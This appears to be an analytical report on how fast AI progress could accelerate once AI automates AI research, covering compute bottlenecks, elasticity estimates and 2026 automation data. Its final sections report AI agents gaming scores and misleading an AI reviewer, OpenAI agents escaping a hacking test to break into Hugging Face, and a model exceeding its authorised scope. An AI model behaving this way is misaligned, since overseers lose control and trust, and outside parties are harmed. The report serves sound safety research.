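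In 2023, Davidson guessed that AI would take less than a year to go from matching professionals at nearly all cognitive tasks to greatly surpassing them. His main reason was that AI that matched professionals would multiply research effort on software more than tenfold, when software efficiency was already doubling about once a year. If ten times the effort meant ten times the speed, software efficiency would double ten times in the first year, a thousandfold increase. That equals three years of AI progress at the recent rate.

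The later paper suggests that the middle step is too generous. At the median values, ten times as many researchers working in parallel would make progress only about twice as fast (10^0.3). A tenfold increase in effort is therefore not enough, although AI at this level would probably provide far more. The two estimates agree fairly well if greatly surpassing humans takes three years of further progress. If it takes six, the median case needs more than two years, and the 2023 guess is too short.

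The 2023 estimate and the later simulation also start from different points. The estimate starts once AI can do all cognitive work, and by then AI may have been doing all AI research for a while. In that case, some of the progress that the simulation counts would have happened before the estimate starts.

*The AI explosion might never happen* argues for a somewhat longer transition than Davidson's but gives no figure. It emphasises two possibilities that Davidson had already raised. Software could be much harder to improve by the time full automation arrives, and progress could have to wait for expensive experiments or for training runs that last months. The 2025 simulation partly allows for both through the lower r, the fixed computing power and the retraining variant, and it still gives a better than even chance of three years of progress within one year.

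*AI 2027* predicts a faster takeoff, with a median forecast of eight months from the superhuman coder, which is roughly at the level of ASARA, to the superintelligent AI researcher. By Davidson's rough conversion, those eight months contain six years of progress, which takes 26 months in the median case above. *AI 2027* then allows five more months for AI to become superintelligent in every field. Davidson tentatively estimates that his own model gives about a 20% chance of an explosion faster than the one in *AI 2027*.

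At the other extreme, Davidson and Houlden cite Erdil and Barnett (2025), who doubt that a software intelligence explosion would last beyond one order of magnitude of algorithmic progress. In the median case, AI makes that much progress in less than three months. If Erdil and Barnett are right, progress would then slow down. Unless developers added many more chips, AI might stay near the level of top human researchers for years, which would be excellent for alignment research.

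### What could make the real interval longer or shorter?

AI may have used up the easy improvements before ASARA exists. If ASARA can speed up software progress 30-fold, for example, slightly weaker AI may already have sped it up tenfold. Davidson and Houlden lowered both r and the initial speed-up to allow for this, but they acknowledge that the main model may still overestimate the explosion. A larger correction would lengthen the period after ASARA. It might not lengthen a window that opens at partial automation, because some of the rapid progress would have happened before AI had fully automated the research.

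The simulation also assumes that progress follows smooth trends. Superhuman AI might discover an entirely new approach and skip several years of progress at once, closing the window early, or the current approach could stop working soon after ASARA, keeping the window open. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that they underestimate the chance of both extremes. These possibilities don't cancel out for someone planning alignment research, because a sudden jump could leave no time to react.

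A related assumption is that each doubling of effective compute will improve AI as much as it has in the past. Developers have trained AI on enormous amounts of existing text. Future AI may need data that doesn't exist yet, such as demonstrations of superhuman research, and producing it could take a lot of computing power. That would lengthen the window, though learning algorithms that get more out of each doubling would shorten it.

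The fixed stock of chips is the clearest conservative assumption, because extra chips can run more AI researchers as well as more experiments. With the paper's median values, doubling the stock would make software progress 2^0.6, or about 1.5, times as fast. A doubling on the first day would cut the time for three years of progress from seven months to a little under five. The effect on a fast explosion would be smaller in practice, because most chips that arrive within seven months would have to be on order already. Chips matter more in slow cases and in the later stages. In the median case, the sixth year of progress takes nearly a year, which gives a developer time to build new data centres. The room for growth is also large, since Forethought estimates that chip technology could improve by about 6 OOMs and chip production on Earth could expand by about 5.

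Human caution, by contrast, would lengthen the interval. The simulation doesn't include pauses for safety or legal checks, and each month spent waiting for them would add about a month.

Weak data is harder to correct for, because it doesn't favour either a longer or a shorter window. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* argues that estimates of r rest on weak data and badly specified models. It finds suggestive but very uncertain evidence that returns are high enough for acceleration, and recommends targeted experiments to narrow the range. The initial speed-up needs better evidence at least as much as r does. Three years of progress could take anywhere from 8 weeks to 29 months depending on the speed-up assumed, and two of the speed-up estimates come from the same five researchers.

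## Does the need for computing power in experiments lengthen the window?

The need for computing power probably lengthens the window, but nobody knows by how much. In the median case of Forethought's August simulation, AI makes three years' worth of progress in about seven months. That assumes enough extra researchers can always make up for a shortage of chips. If they can't, a given stock of chips limits how fast software can improve, and even a high limit could turn those seven months into several years. The answer depends mainly on whether better software also reduces the computing power that experiments need.

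### The objection

Researchers usually have to train a model to find out whether a change to a training method works, and that takes chips. An enormous AI workforce could choose its experiments more carefully and waste less computing power on bugs. But eventually every chip would be running a well-chosen experiment, and extra researchers would add little. The easy discoveries would also run out, so each further improvement would take more experiments than the last.

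Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note by Davidson, treats this as the best objection to a software intelligence explosion. Davidson makes it precise with a *constant elasticity of substitution* (CES) production function, which economists use to describe how well one input can replace another:

pace of software progress = (w × C^ρ + (1 − w) × L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

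C is the computing power available for experiments, L is research labour, and w is the weight of computing power. C, L and the pace are measured relative to today, so each starts at 1. The *substitution parameter*, ρ (rho), measures how well labour can replace computing power. At ρ = 1 the two are interchangeable. At ρ = 0 the formula becomes the one in Forethought's August paper, where more labour always helps, but with diminishing returns.

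When ρ is below zero, the pace has a hard limit. As L grows towards infinity, L^ρ approaches zero, so the pace can't rise above w^(1/ρ) × C. If labour and computing power have equal weight, as Davidson assumes, the limit with today's chips is 2^(−1/ρ).

### From speed limits to minimum windows

A limit on the speed of software progress implies a minimum length for the post-ASARA interval. Achieving three years' worth of AI progress through software alone requires six years of software progress at the recent rate. If software can improve at most 32 times as fast as that, the interval lasts at least 6/32 of a year, or a little over two months.

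| ρ | Maximum speed of software progress | Minimum time for 3 years of AI progress | Minimum time for 6 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 times | 3 years | 6 years |
| −0.5 | 4 times | 18 months | 3 years |
| −0.4 | 6 times | 13 months | 25 months |
| −0.2 | 32 times | 2 months | 4 to 5 months |
| −0.15 | 100 times | 3 weeks | 6 weeks |
| −0.1 | 1,000 times | 2 days | 4 days |
| 0 | No limit | None | None |

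Davidson reports that economists' estimates for other industries run from about −1.2 to −0.15, which covers nearly the whole table. Near −1.2, humans would have years with AI that can do all AI research, while near −0.15 the limit on computing power would hardly matter.

The weight w matters as much as ρ. If companies divide their research budgets sensibly, computing power's share of spending should roughly equal its weight. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* puts that share at about two thirds. The speed limit at ρ = −0.2 would then be 1.5^5, or about 8 times instead of 32, and three years of progress would take at least nine months. But the researchers surveyed for *AI 2027* expected a tenth of the computing power to slow them by only 40%. That implies a weight of about a fifth, which would raise the limit at the same ρ to about 3,000 times. The spending data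 and the researchers' guesses therefore give speed limits that differ by a factor of several hundred, even for the same ρ.

The limit would rise in proportion to the stock of chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year. If a developer's chips kept growing at that rate, the minimum time for three years of progress would fall from three years to about 14 months at ρ = −1, and from 13 months to about 8 at ρ = −0.4. At ρ = −0.2, the minimum is already two months, which is too short for new chips to matter much. So a compute bottleneck can guarantee a window of about a year, but it can't guarantee several years unless the supply of chips stalls.

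### Why a mild bottleneck could matter more than its speed limit suggests

The minimum times in the table assume unlimited AI labour from the first day and no increase in the difficulty of finding improvements. Both assumptions shorten the window.

A more realistic calculation uses the CES formula in the median case of the August simulation. ASARA is equivalent to about 230 times today's labour, after the simulation's allowance for duplicated effort. Labour and computing power have equal weight, chips stay fixed, and each experiment uses as much computing power as before.

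| ρ | Initial speed-up | Returns to software research (r) just after ASARA | Time for 1 year of AI progress | Time for 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 times | 1.2 | 6 weeks | 4 months |
| −0.1 | 11 times | 0.9 | 2 to 3 months | 18 months |
| −0.2 | 7.5 times | 0.6 | 4 to 5 months | Nearly 6 years |
| −0.4 | 4 times | 0.2 | 10 months | About 22 years |

The third row is the most surprising. Its initial speed-up is almost the same as the 8 times that Davidson and Houlden chose as their median, yet three years of progress takes nearly six years instead of seven months. Progress is held back because labour becomes so plentiful relative to chips that extra labour helps only half as much as before, not because of the 32-fold speed limit. This halves the returns to software research, r, and the central estimate of 1.2 is already only slightly above the level below which progress starts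 slowing down.

Davidson uses the same formula but thinks values of ρ between −0.2 and 0 make little difference until AI labour has grown by about five orders of magnitude, so a bottleneck of that size wouldn't block an explosion in its early stages. With a thousand times today's labour, progress is 32 times as fast as today if ρ = 0 and about 10 times as fast if ρ = −0.2. Progress speeds up dramatically in both cases, but the window is about three times as long if ρ = −0.2. His comparison also takes the amount of labour as given and leaves out the growing difficulty of finding improvements.

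The calculation counts part of the bottleneck twice, because Davidson and Houlden had already lowered r a little to account for fixed computing power. It therefore somewhat understates progress. More seriously, it assumes that the computing power needed for each experiment never falls. If each doubling of software let a developer run about a quarter more equally informative experiments on the same chips, the pace would not slow over these three years' worth of progress, even with ρ well below zero.

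At recent rates, software would just about meet that condition. Training efficiency doubles roughly once for every three doublings of software in Forethought's broad sense, so each software doubling allows about 26% more training runs for models of a *fixed* ability. The main dispute is whether researchers would still learn as much from those runs once the frontier has moved on.

### Epoch's argument from manufacturing

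The most influential version of the economic argument is Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. It starts from Epoch's earlier finding that a runaway software loop would be about as likely as not if researchers' effort were the only input, a condition Epoch considers unrealistic. Of the software fields Epoch has studied, AI has had both the fastest growth in computing power for experiments and the fastest software progress, each about three- to fourfold a year. This suggests that experiments are at least an important input.

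Epoch AI had no estimate of ρ for AI research, so it used one from American manufacturing, where Oberfield and Raval (2014) estimated that the *elasticity of substitution* between labour and capital, σ (sigma), was 0.7. Since σ = 1/(1 − ρ), this corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4. Inputs with σ below 1 are *complements*, which means a shortage of one limits how useful the other can be, and inputs with σ above 1 are *substitutes*. Epoch concludes that complementarity this strong would make a software-only explosion fizzle out within one order of magnitude of improvement.

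Davidson writes that he isn't sure where this last claim comes from, but the calculation above roughly supports it. At ρ = −0.4, software progress starts about four times as fast as today and falls back to today's pace after nine or ten doublings. By then, AI has made slightly more than a year's worth of progress, or about one OOM of effective compute. So the question is whether an estimate from manufacturing is any guide to AI research. Epoch rates its own evidence as low quality and doesn't rule out an elasticity of 1 or more.

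Epoch also notes that people have already automated much research work, through software libraries, laboratory equipment and AI coding tools, without any explosion in scientific progress. This is a reasonable argument about partial automation, where the remaining human tasks limit the pace. It applies less to the case where AI can do all the research and only chips are scarce.

### Davidson's replies

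Davidson's most important claim is that a developer needs only one method of improving AI that avoids the bottleneck. It could extrapolate from small experiments, design much better ones, build tools around existing models, or have AI generate its own training data. The CES formula treats research as a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link, but in practice a developer can choose whichever method makes the best use of abundant labour. This is a good reason to expect a higher ρ than in a factory, which has fewer ways to make a washing machine. However, the method that needs the fewest chips may be the first to stop producing gains, as Cunningham and colleagues warn about some kinds of optimisation. The developer would then have to go back to methods that use more computing power.

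He also finds the speed limits implausibly low. At ρ = −0.4, a developer that suddenly had trillions of superintelligent researchers could speed up software progress only sixfold. Davidson considers any limit below 10 implausible and a limit below 30 somewhat implausible, so he thinks ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0. He bases this on his own reasoning and on conversations with AI researchers about what they could do with unlimited labour, such as stopping unpromising experiments early and optimising every piece of code. This is the most direct evidence he offers about AI research, but it is intuition about a situation nobody has seen. Davidson acknowledges that a sceptic can accept a low limit.

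The reply that experiments will need less computing power would weaken the objection most if it were right. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Labour and experiments would then both grow during the explosion, so no essential input would stay fixed. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* had already warned against relying on this, because software progress elsewhere may not do much to reduce the computing power that the necessary experiments require.

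A sceptic can add that only experiments close to the size of the largest training runs matter. Better algorithms don't increase their number, because developers use the same algorithms to train a bigger frontier model. Davidson replies that algorithmic progress should then have slowed over the past ten years, and it hasn't. The number of near-frontier experiments the world can run fell in that time, because the largest training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI chips. But research staffs also grew a great deal, which could have made up for having fewer large experiments. The history shows that progress can continue without more near-frontier experiments, but not that it could continue ten times as fast.

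Davidson also objects that economists' estimates count workers without allowing for smarter or faster ones. In a survey he cites, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster AI progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. Their median answer was six times. If they are right, ρ can't be as low as −0.4 with equal weights, because replacing average staff with the best humans would speed up progress more than that value allows even with infinite labour. However, eight guesses are weak evidence, and the respondents were estimating the value of talent like their own.

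Davidson's argument from long-run data is weaker. Estimates that cover longer periods tend to give a ρ closer to zero, and a formula with ρ = 0 describes long-run economic growth well. The economist Charles Jones suggests that a sudden supply of extra workers doesn't help much at first, but that people later invent ways of working that use them better. Davidson thinks fast AI researchers could reorganise their work in days or weeks instead of decades. But the long-run data come from economies in which capital grew along with everything else, so they don't show what happens when labour grows a hundredfold and capital stays fixed. Fast-thinking AI may also need to run experiments to find out which new ways of working succeed, and thinking faster doesn't shorten the experiments.

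Economists estimate ρ from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies by a factor of about two, while an intelligence explosion would change that ratio by several orders of magnitude. Davidson treats this as a reason not to rely on the low estimates, but it is an equally good reason not to rely on his own range of −0.2 to 0.

He ends with a very tentative 10–40% chance that an explosion happens despite compute bottlenecks. He defines an explosion as at least five orders of magnitude of growth in effective training compute within a year, without more hardware, which is about five years of AI progress. Forethought's March report assumed ρ = 0, which he now considers probably a little too high. The August simulation makes the same assumption, so its headline chances don't include a hard compute bottleneck.

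### Does the formula depend on where you start?

Ryan Greenblatt objects that the speed limit depends on an arbitrary baseline. Suppose a company has today's chips but only one researcher, Bob, who is about as good as a typical employee but thinks ten times more slowly. Using ρ = −0.4, someone in that world could conclude that billions of superintelligences would speed up progress only a few times compared with Bob working alone. Real companies are already far more than a few times faster than Bob. The formula is symmetric, so one could also conclude that modern chips would make a company with today's staff and a single abacus only a few times faster.

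Applying the formula to today's companies therefore assumes that neither labour nor computing power is already the bottleneck. Greenblatt thinks that would be an astonishing coincidence, because the two have grown so unevenly. He estimates that computing power for AI experiments has grown by about 8 orders of magnitude in 13 years, while the number of researchers has grown by only 3 or 4 orders of magnitude. If the two were strong complements, chips should by now be so plentiful relative to researchers that companies would spend a shrinking share of their budgets on them, but that share keeps growing.

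Davidson replied that equal weights fairly describe the present, since companies pay enormous salaries for top researchers and their researchers still ask for more chips. But he accepted the historical argument as strong evidence against the simple formula, and said it made him lean further towards a ρ above −0.2.

He thinks the argument is much weaker if the scarce input is near-frontier experiments rather than raw computing power. The number of such experiments companies can run has not grown by many orders of magnitude, because frontier models have grown too. Companies would also have to keep buying more chips just to run the same number of experiments, which would explain their spending.

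In another thought experiment that also applies to this version, Greenblatt imagines a company with OpenAI's chips, run by aliens who think ten times more slowly and whose best researcher is only as good as OpenAI's typical one. The company would presumably be much slower than OpenAI, perhaps ten times slower. It would then be strange if becoming faster and smarter stopped helping at exactly the level that human researchers happen to have reached. Davidson considers this the strongest argument against the near-frontier version, though not a decisive one. The aliens wouldn't have time to use all their chips and wouldn't ask for more, whereas OpenAI's researchers do ask for more, so computing power for experiments is already a constraint.

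### What four AI companies bought

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, August 2025) was the first attempt to estimate the elasticity from data on AI companies. They collected 27 observations, each of one company in one year, covering OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

Whitfill and Wu estimate σ from how companies respond to prices. When chips get cheaper relative to staff, a company that can easily substitute one for the other will buy so many more chips that they take up a larger share of its spending. A company that needs the two in fairly fixed proportions will buy only slightly more chips, so their share will fall. Whitfill and Wu compare the ratio of computing power to staff with the ratio of wages to the price of computing power, and σ is the slope of that relationship.

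| Version of the model | Estimated σ | Standard error | Equivalent ρ | What it implies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour and raw computing power | 2.58 | 0.34 | 0.6 | No speed limit |
| Labour and near-frontier experiments | −0.10 | 0.18 | Extremely negative | Extra labour alone adds nothing |

A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate of −0.10 is within the margin of error of zero. At an elasticity of zero, labour and experiments are useful only in fixed proportions.

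The two versions use the same purchases but give different results because they use different prices. One uses the price of raw computing power, which fell sharply relative to wages. Companies shifted their spending towards computing power, which looks like substitution. The other uses the price of a single experiment at frontier scale, which rose faster than wages because frontier models grew so quickly. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on these experiments. Buyers who keep paying for something as its price rises probably can't do without it, so the same shift looks like complementarity.

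The second version has a serious data problem. Few companies publish how much computing power they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu assume it was always a third of what each company used for training, a ratio they take from a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This makes the number of frontier experiments in their data the same for every company and every year, so they acknowledge that this estimate "could be badly wrong". Their result would not change if the true ratio was different but constant, but it could change a lot if the ratio moved over time. Cunningham and colleagues cite a much higher estimate for the same company and year, with experiments taking 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing power and final training runs 10%.

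The first version is not very robust either. Restricting the data to 2020 onwards lowers σ from 2.58 to 1.49, and a different way of calculating the price of computing power lowers it to 0.89. Whitfill and Wu call the results of their checks qualitatively similar, but 0.89 implies complements, while the other two estimates imply substitutes. A σ of 0.89 corresponds to a ρ of about −0.12 and, with equal weights, a speed limit of about 300 times. They also point out that if the first version were correct, controlling for the size of training runs should not change the estimate, but doing so changes it completely.

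Taken literally, an elasticity of zero would mean that having more or better researchers can't speed up progress at all on today's chips, which is hard to reconcile with the salaries companies pay. An elasticity of 2.58 would mean that enough clever researchers would need hardly any experiments, which is also hard to believe. The data favour neither Epoch's −0.4 nor Davidson's range of −0.2 to 0.

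### Evidence since then

More recent work hasn't settled the question. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues described Whitfill and Wu's findings as inconclusive and listed no newer estimate. They suggest that AI companies could randomly vary the staff and computing power they give research teams and compare the results. Companies could save money by varying AI labour instead of human labour, or spend even less by asking research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the staff, twice the chips, or both.

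*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) also calls the evidence mixed. Its 22 co-authors include Davidson, Eth, and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic. On their reading of the limited data, a software-driven explosion is impossible if the computing power needed for experiments grows in proportion to frontier training runs. They don't know whether it does. Small experiments may reveal little about what works at the frontier, but researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small scales, and further research could improve this extrapolation.

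In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) assume the strongest form of the bottleneck, in which experimental computing power is the only input to algorithmic progress. They chose this assumption partly because it is simple, and they say it rules out a software-only explosion. In their model, ASARA would not speed up software progress at all, so the length of the post-ASARA interval would depend entirely on how quickly companies could add chips.

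### Does alignment research face the same bottleneck?

The estimates above are about research that makes AI more capable. If alignment research needs experiments just as much, a shortage of computing power slows both equally. AI then does no more alignment research before reaching any given level of capability, but people have more months to check the results, argue about them and decide what to do. The extra time matters a lot if human judgement is the scarcest resource.

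Some alignment research probably needs much less computing power than capabilities research. Conceptual work needs almost none beyond what it takes to run the AI researchers. Studying the inside of an existing model, or testing whether monitoring catches its attempts at sabotage, usually takes far less computing power than training a new model. If so, a shortage of chips would hold back capabilities more than alignment.

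An example with invented weights shows how large the difference could be. Suppose ρ is −0.2, and experiments have a weight of one half in capabilities research but only a tenth in alignment research. ASARA's extra labour would make capabilities research about 7.5 times as fast and alignment research about 90 times as fast. The ceilings are even further apart, at 32 times and 100,000 times. The 100,000 figure isn't a realistic forecast, since people couldn't check work at anything like that speed, but it seems right that research that depends mostly on thinking would speed up more.

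Other alignment research could need *more* computing power. A new training method meant to make AI honest has to work on the most capable model, and some failures, such as skilled deception, may not appear in smaller ones. Testing such a method properly could mean repeating part of a frontier training run several times. Alignment researchers may not be able to take the risk that a result from a small model won't carry over. Capabilities researchers often can, because they would only end up with a disappointing model. For this kind of alignment work, a computing bottleneck would lengthen the window, but less of the research would be finished by the time AI reached a given level of capability.

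How a company divides its chips would also matter more. With a hard bottleneck, assigning another million AI researchers to alignment achieves little if they have no chips for experiments. Each field's speed limit is proportional to the computing power it gets. If a developer raised alignment's share of its experimental computing power from 5% to 20%, at the expense of capabilities, the limit for alignment research would quadruple, and the limit for capabilities research would fall by about a sixth.

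## Where do the AI systems of 2026 stand on these trajectories?

The AI systems of 2026 can do useful alignment research when automatic tests score the results, but they failed at open-ended projects in the best available test. Their distance from full automation is harder to judge because most of the figures come from AI companies, and the best-known ones measure how much of the work AI does rather than how much faster AI improves as a result.

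### Why a lot of automation can mean little acceleration

In an early survey, Anthropic's staff said they used Claude, the company's AI model, in 60% of their work, but estimated that it made them only 50% more productive. Most said they could "fully delegate" no more than a fifth of their work. They would otherwise have skipped about a quarter of the work they did with Claude's help, such as building interactive dashboards, and it's unclear how much of that extra work speeds up development of the next model.

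Later figures are larger. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic report that engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. But according to The Decoder, the eightfold figure overstates the gain in productivity. The median employee estimated a fourfold gain, and Anthropic thinks even that is somewhat high. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* explains that human review of the code became the new bottleneck.

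Even if the fourfold estimate is right, AI progress could speed up by much less. For a rough calculation, suppose the estimate applies to only half of researchers' work (an invented share). Their work as a whole then goes 1/(0.5 + 0.5/4) = 1.6 times as fast. If labour and computing power matter equally, as Forethought assumes, and computing power stays fixed, software progress speeds up by the square root of 1.6, or about 26%. Software accounts for only half of AI progress, so AI progress overall speeds up by about 13%.

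| What speeds up | Factor |
|---|---|
| Lines of code per engineer | 8 |
| Productivity, by employees' own estimate | 4 |
| All research work, if AI helps with half of it | 1.6 |
| Software progress | 1.26 |
| AI progress | 1.13 |

AI progress can therefore be only 13% faster even with an eightfold increase in code. The example's 26% software gain is somewhat above the 10% at which Forethought's gradual-ramp variant begins.

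In its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a safety report from September 2026, Anthropic found no sustained twofold acceleration in AI progress. That fits the calculation, but AI could still be helping researchers a great deal. On the same assumptions, doubling the pace of AI progress through software alone would require software progress to triple, and researchers would have to be nine times as productive to achieve that.

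### What Anthropic and OpenAI measured

Anthropic published a prototype "R&D Automation Index" in September 2026. It uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. At AL3, AI "collaborates" by doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads" by completing most of a task from a high-level prompt under human supervision. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. It collaborated on or led more than 90% of the work, but had not reached AL5 in any area.

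To build the index, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into a hierarchy with 378 categories at the most detailed level. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out these tasks, and a separate Claude evaluator assigned the grades (IT之家, *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*, 2026). Claude therefore graded its own contribution, and the written records may miss work that leaves little trace, such as two researchers deciding in conversation to drop a project.

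The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months looks explosive partly because the figure counts only work that has reached AL4, and a modest improvement in ability can bring many similar tasks to that level at once. Most of the remaining work is already at AL3, so the figure could jump again without a large gain in ability.

Anthropic's 26% is close to the 20% at which Davidson's interval starts, but the two percentages measure different things. By Davidson's standard, Anthropic's figure is too high because work at AL4 still needs a human supervisor, but it also leaves out tasks that AI could take over if the company spent a year reorganising around it. If these errors roughly cancel out, AI research passed the 20% mark in the summer of 2026. Davidson's median interval, adjusted to two to three years for faster software progress, would then put full automation between mid-2028 and mid-2029,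 though it could come much earlier or later.

OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher slightly earlier, by March 2028. It announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had already reached its goal of an automated "research intern". It defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

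By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Before June, agents had worked fewer total hours than people. The median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the heaviest tenth of users were using more than $7,000. Researchers were also running more experiments per person than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, though the company's computing power had grown a lot too.

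eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the 3.1 figure measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. If each agent-day were worth a researcher's day, OpenAI would have 4.1 times its human research labour, compared with 900 times for ASARA. At Forethought's median value for the returns to parallel labour, software progress would then be about 1.5 times as fast (4.1^0.3), and AI progress about 1.3 times as fast.

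The agents' success rate better indicates what they can do alone. OpenAI had an AI classifier judge whether agents completed the tasks that researchers gave them, and found that success rates generally rose between January and July. However, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The results also exclude tasks whose outcome the classifier couldn't determine. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat.

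High-level planning was only a tiny part of the agents' output. People still set priorities, judged which ideas to pursue, and decided whether to scale up a system. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind its measurements, because the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up a growing share of its researchers' time.

### Is AI progress sustaining itself yet?

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index adds 9% to research productivity, short of the 15% needed. They spread the fourfold gain that Anthropic's engineers reported over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8 (1.09^16 ≈ 4). A 15% gain per point would have required a total gain of more than ninefold.

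They think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. In a survey by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would make each point worth only 2% to 4%. This suggests that AI was well below the threshold on average over the period.

But the average could hide a recent change. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, each would have added 19%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues believe the gain per point has been rising, so their result describes the past year and a half better than the present.

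The overall pace of AI progress is a poor early warning that improvements have begun to compound from one generation of AI to the next. In the model of *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), compounding can begin before anyone sees progress accelerate. Progress can also be fast without compounding, for example because a company is buying more chips.

AI companies have better evidence but publish little of it. Anthropic acknowledged in June 2026 that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up its own development. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its small sample and how it framed the questions. It also objected that the report overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation.

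Cunningham and colleagues say the most helpful data would show how fast algorithms improve inside the companies, how the companies divide research spending between people, experiments and AI labour, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to its own employees'. This might eventually provide an independent check.

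### Can AI already do alignment research?

The AI systems of 2026 can do some kinds of alignment research, particularly work whose results a computer can score. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested teams of five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8. Each team tried to fix one known failure in a small open model. The ten failures included deception, power seeking and sycophancy, which here means giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs.

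The agents read the literature, proposed a training method, and trained the small model on a single chip for about 30 minutes. They then received scores on three to five tests of the failure and could keep trying for up to 48 hours. They weren't allowed to copy answers from a stronger model or to train on the test questions. The evaluator also disqualified any method that significantly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or instruction following.

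For all ten failures, the best methods also did better than the original model on a test the agents had never seen. The improvement carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. But in two comparisons on sycophancy, the full team closed only 23% and 29% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 researchers, who had worked in AI safety for an average of 2.5 years, to spend up to eight hours each devising methods. Their ideas covered seven of the ten failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favored the agents, because the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while each of the agents' results was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Still, the ability to make that many attempts is a large part of what AI offers, and an agent cost about $4 an hour, far less than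 the $150 paid to a researcher. Giving agents a human idea to start from made no difference to their results.

In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. This is closer to the plan for automated alignment, in which each generation of AI helps align the next. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on an audit of all ten failures, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. However, Sonnet 5 had been optimising for that same audit, so the score probably overstates how well it did. The audit also covers only ten failures, and Anthropic's training had to address many more.

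Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of the agents' 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting the same method in the hope of a lucky score. In eight attempts, agents misled the AI reviewer that had to approve each plan. None of these became a reported result, but Chen and colleagues note that the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

They also expect alignment research of this kind to slow down compared with work on capabilities. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each test was quick. More serious failures may appear only after a model has worked on something for days, so each experiment would take much longer. Agents also can't improve a score for a failure nobody has discovered yet.

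### What happens when there is no score?

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished machine learning papers and gave each to an agent. The agents had six days, $3,000 of AI use, additional computing power for experiments, and internet access, but they couldn't look up the answers because the human papers weren't public. The original researchers then reviewed the agents' papers as if for a leading conference.

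The agents did all the engineering without help, but made little progress on the questions. The reviewers gave the papers overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had proposed directions much like those the human researchers took, then dismissed them after trying them on small or artificial datasets. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours. They asked other AI systems to review their drafts dozens of times and never got an acceptance, but responded by adding caveats instead of changing their approach. Both finished with more than half of their AI budget unused.

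These agents also ran on Claude Opus 4.8, the model that beat 28 researchers in the other experiment. The contrast suggests that this model can improve a method when it gets reliable feedback on whether its last change helped. It is much worse at noticing that a whole approach has failed, even when its reviewers say so. Alignment research without agreed tests depends heavily on that kind of judgement.

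Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew they were grading AI-written work. They may also have preferred their own way of answering the question. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, using the company's own agent software, and saw nearly all the same failures. They had not yet tested newer models such as Claude Opus 5.

Research judgement appears to be improving. Cunningham and colleagues cite a comparison by Anthropic in which Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the models of 2025. But picking a good next step is easier than running a project for six days, where early mistakes affect everything that follows.

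### Has control already begun to fail?

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test of their hacking skills and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. OpenAI shut down the service it used for training, restored it with tighter restrictions, and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment.

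A later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Reuters reported in September, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the public release it had planned for October.

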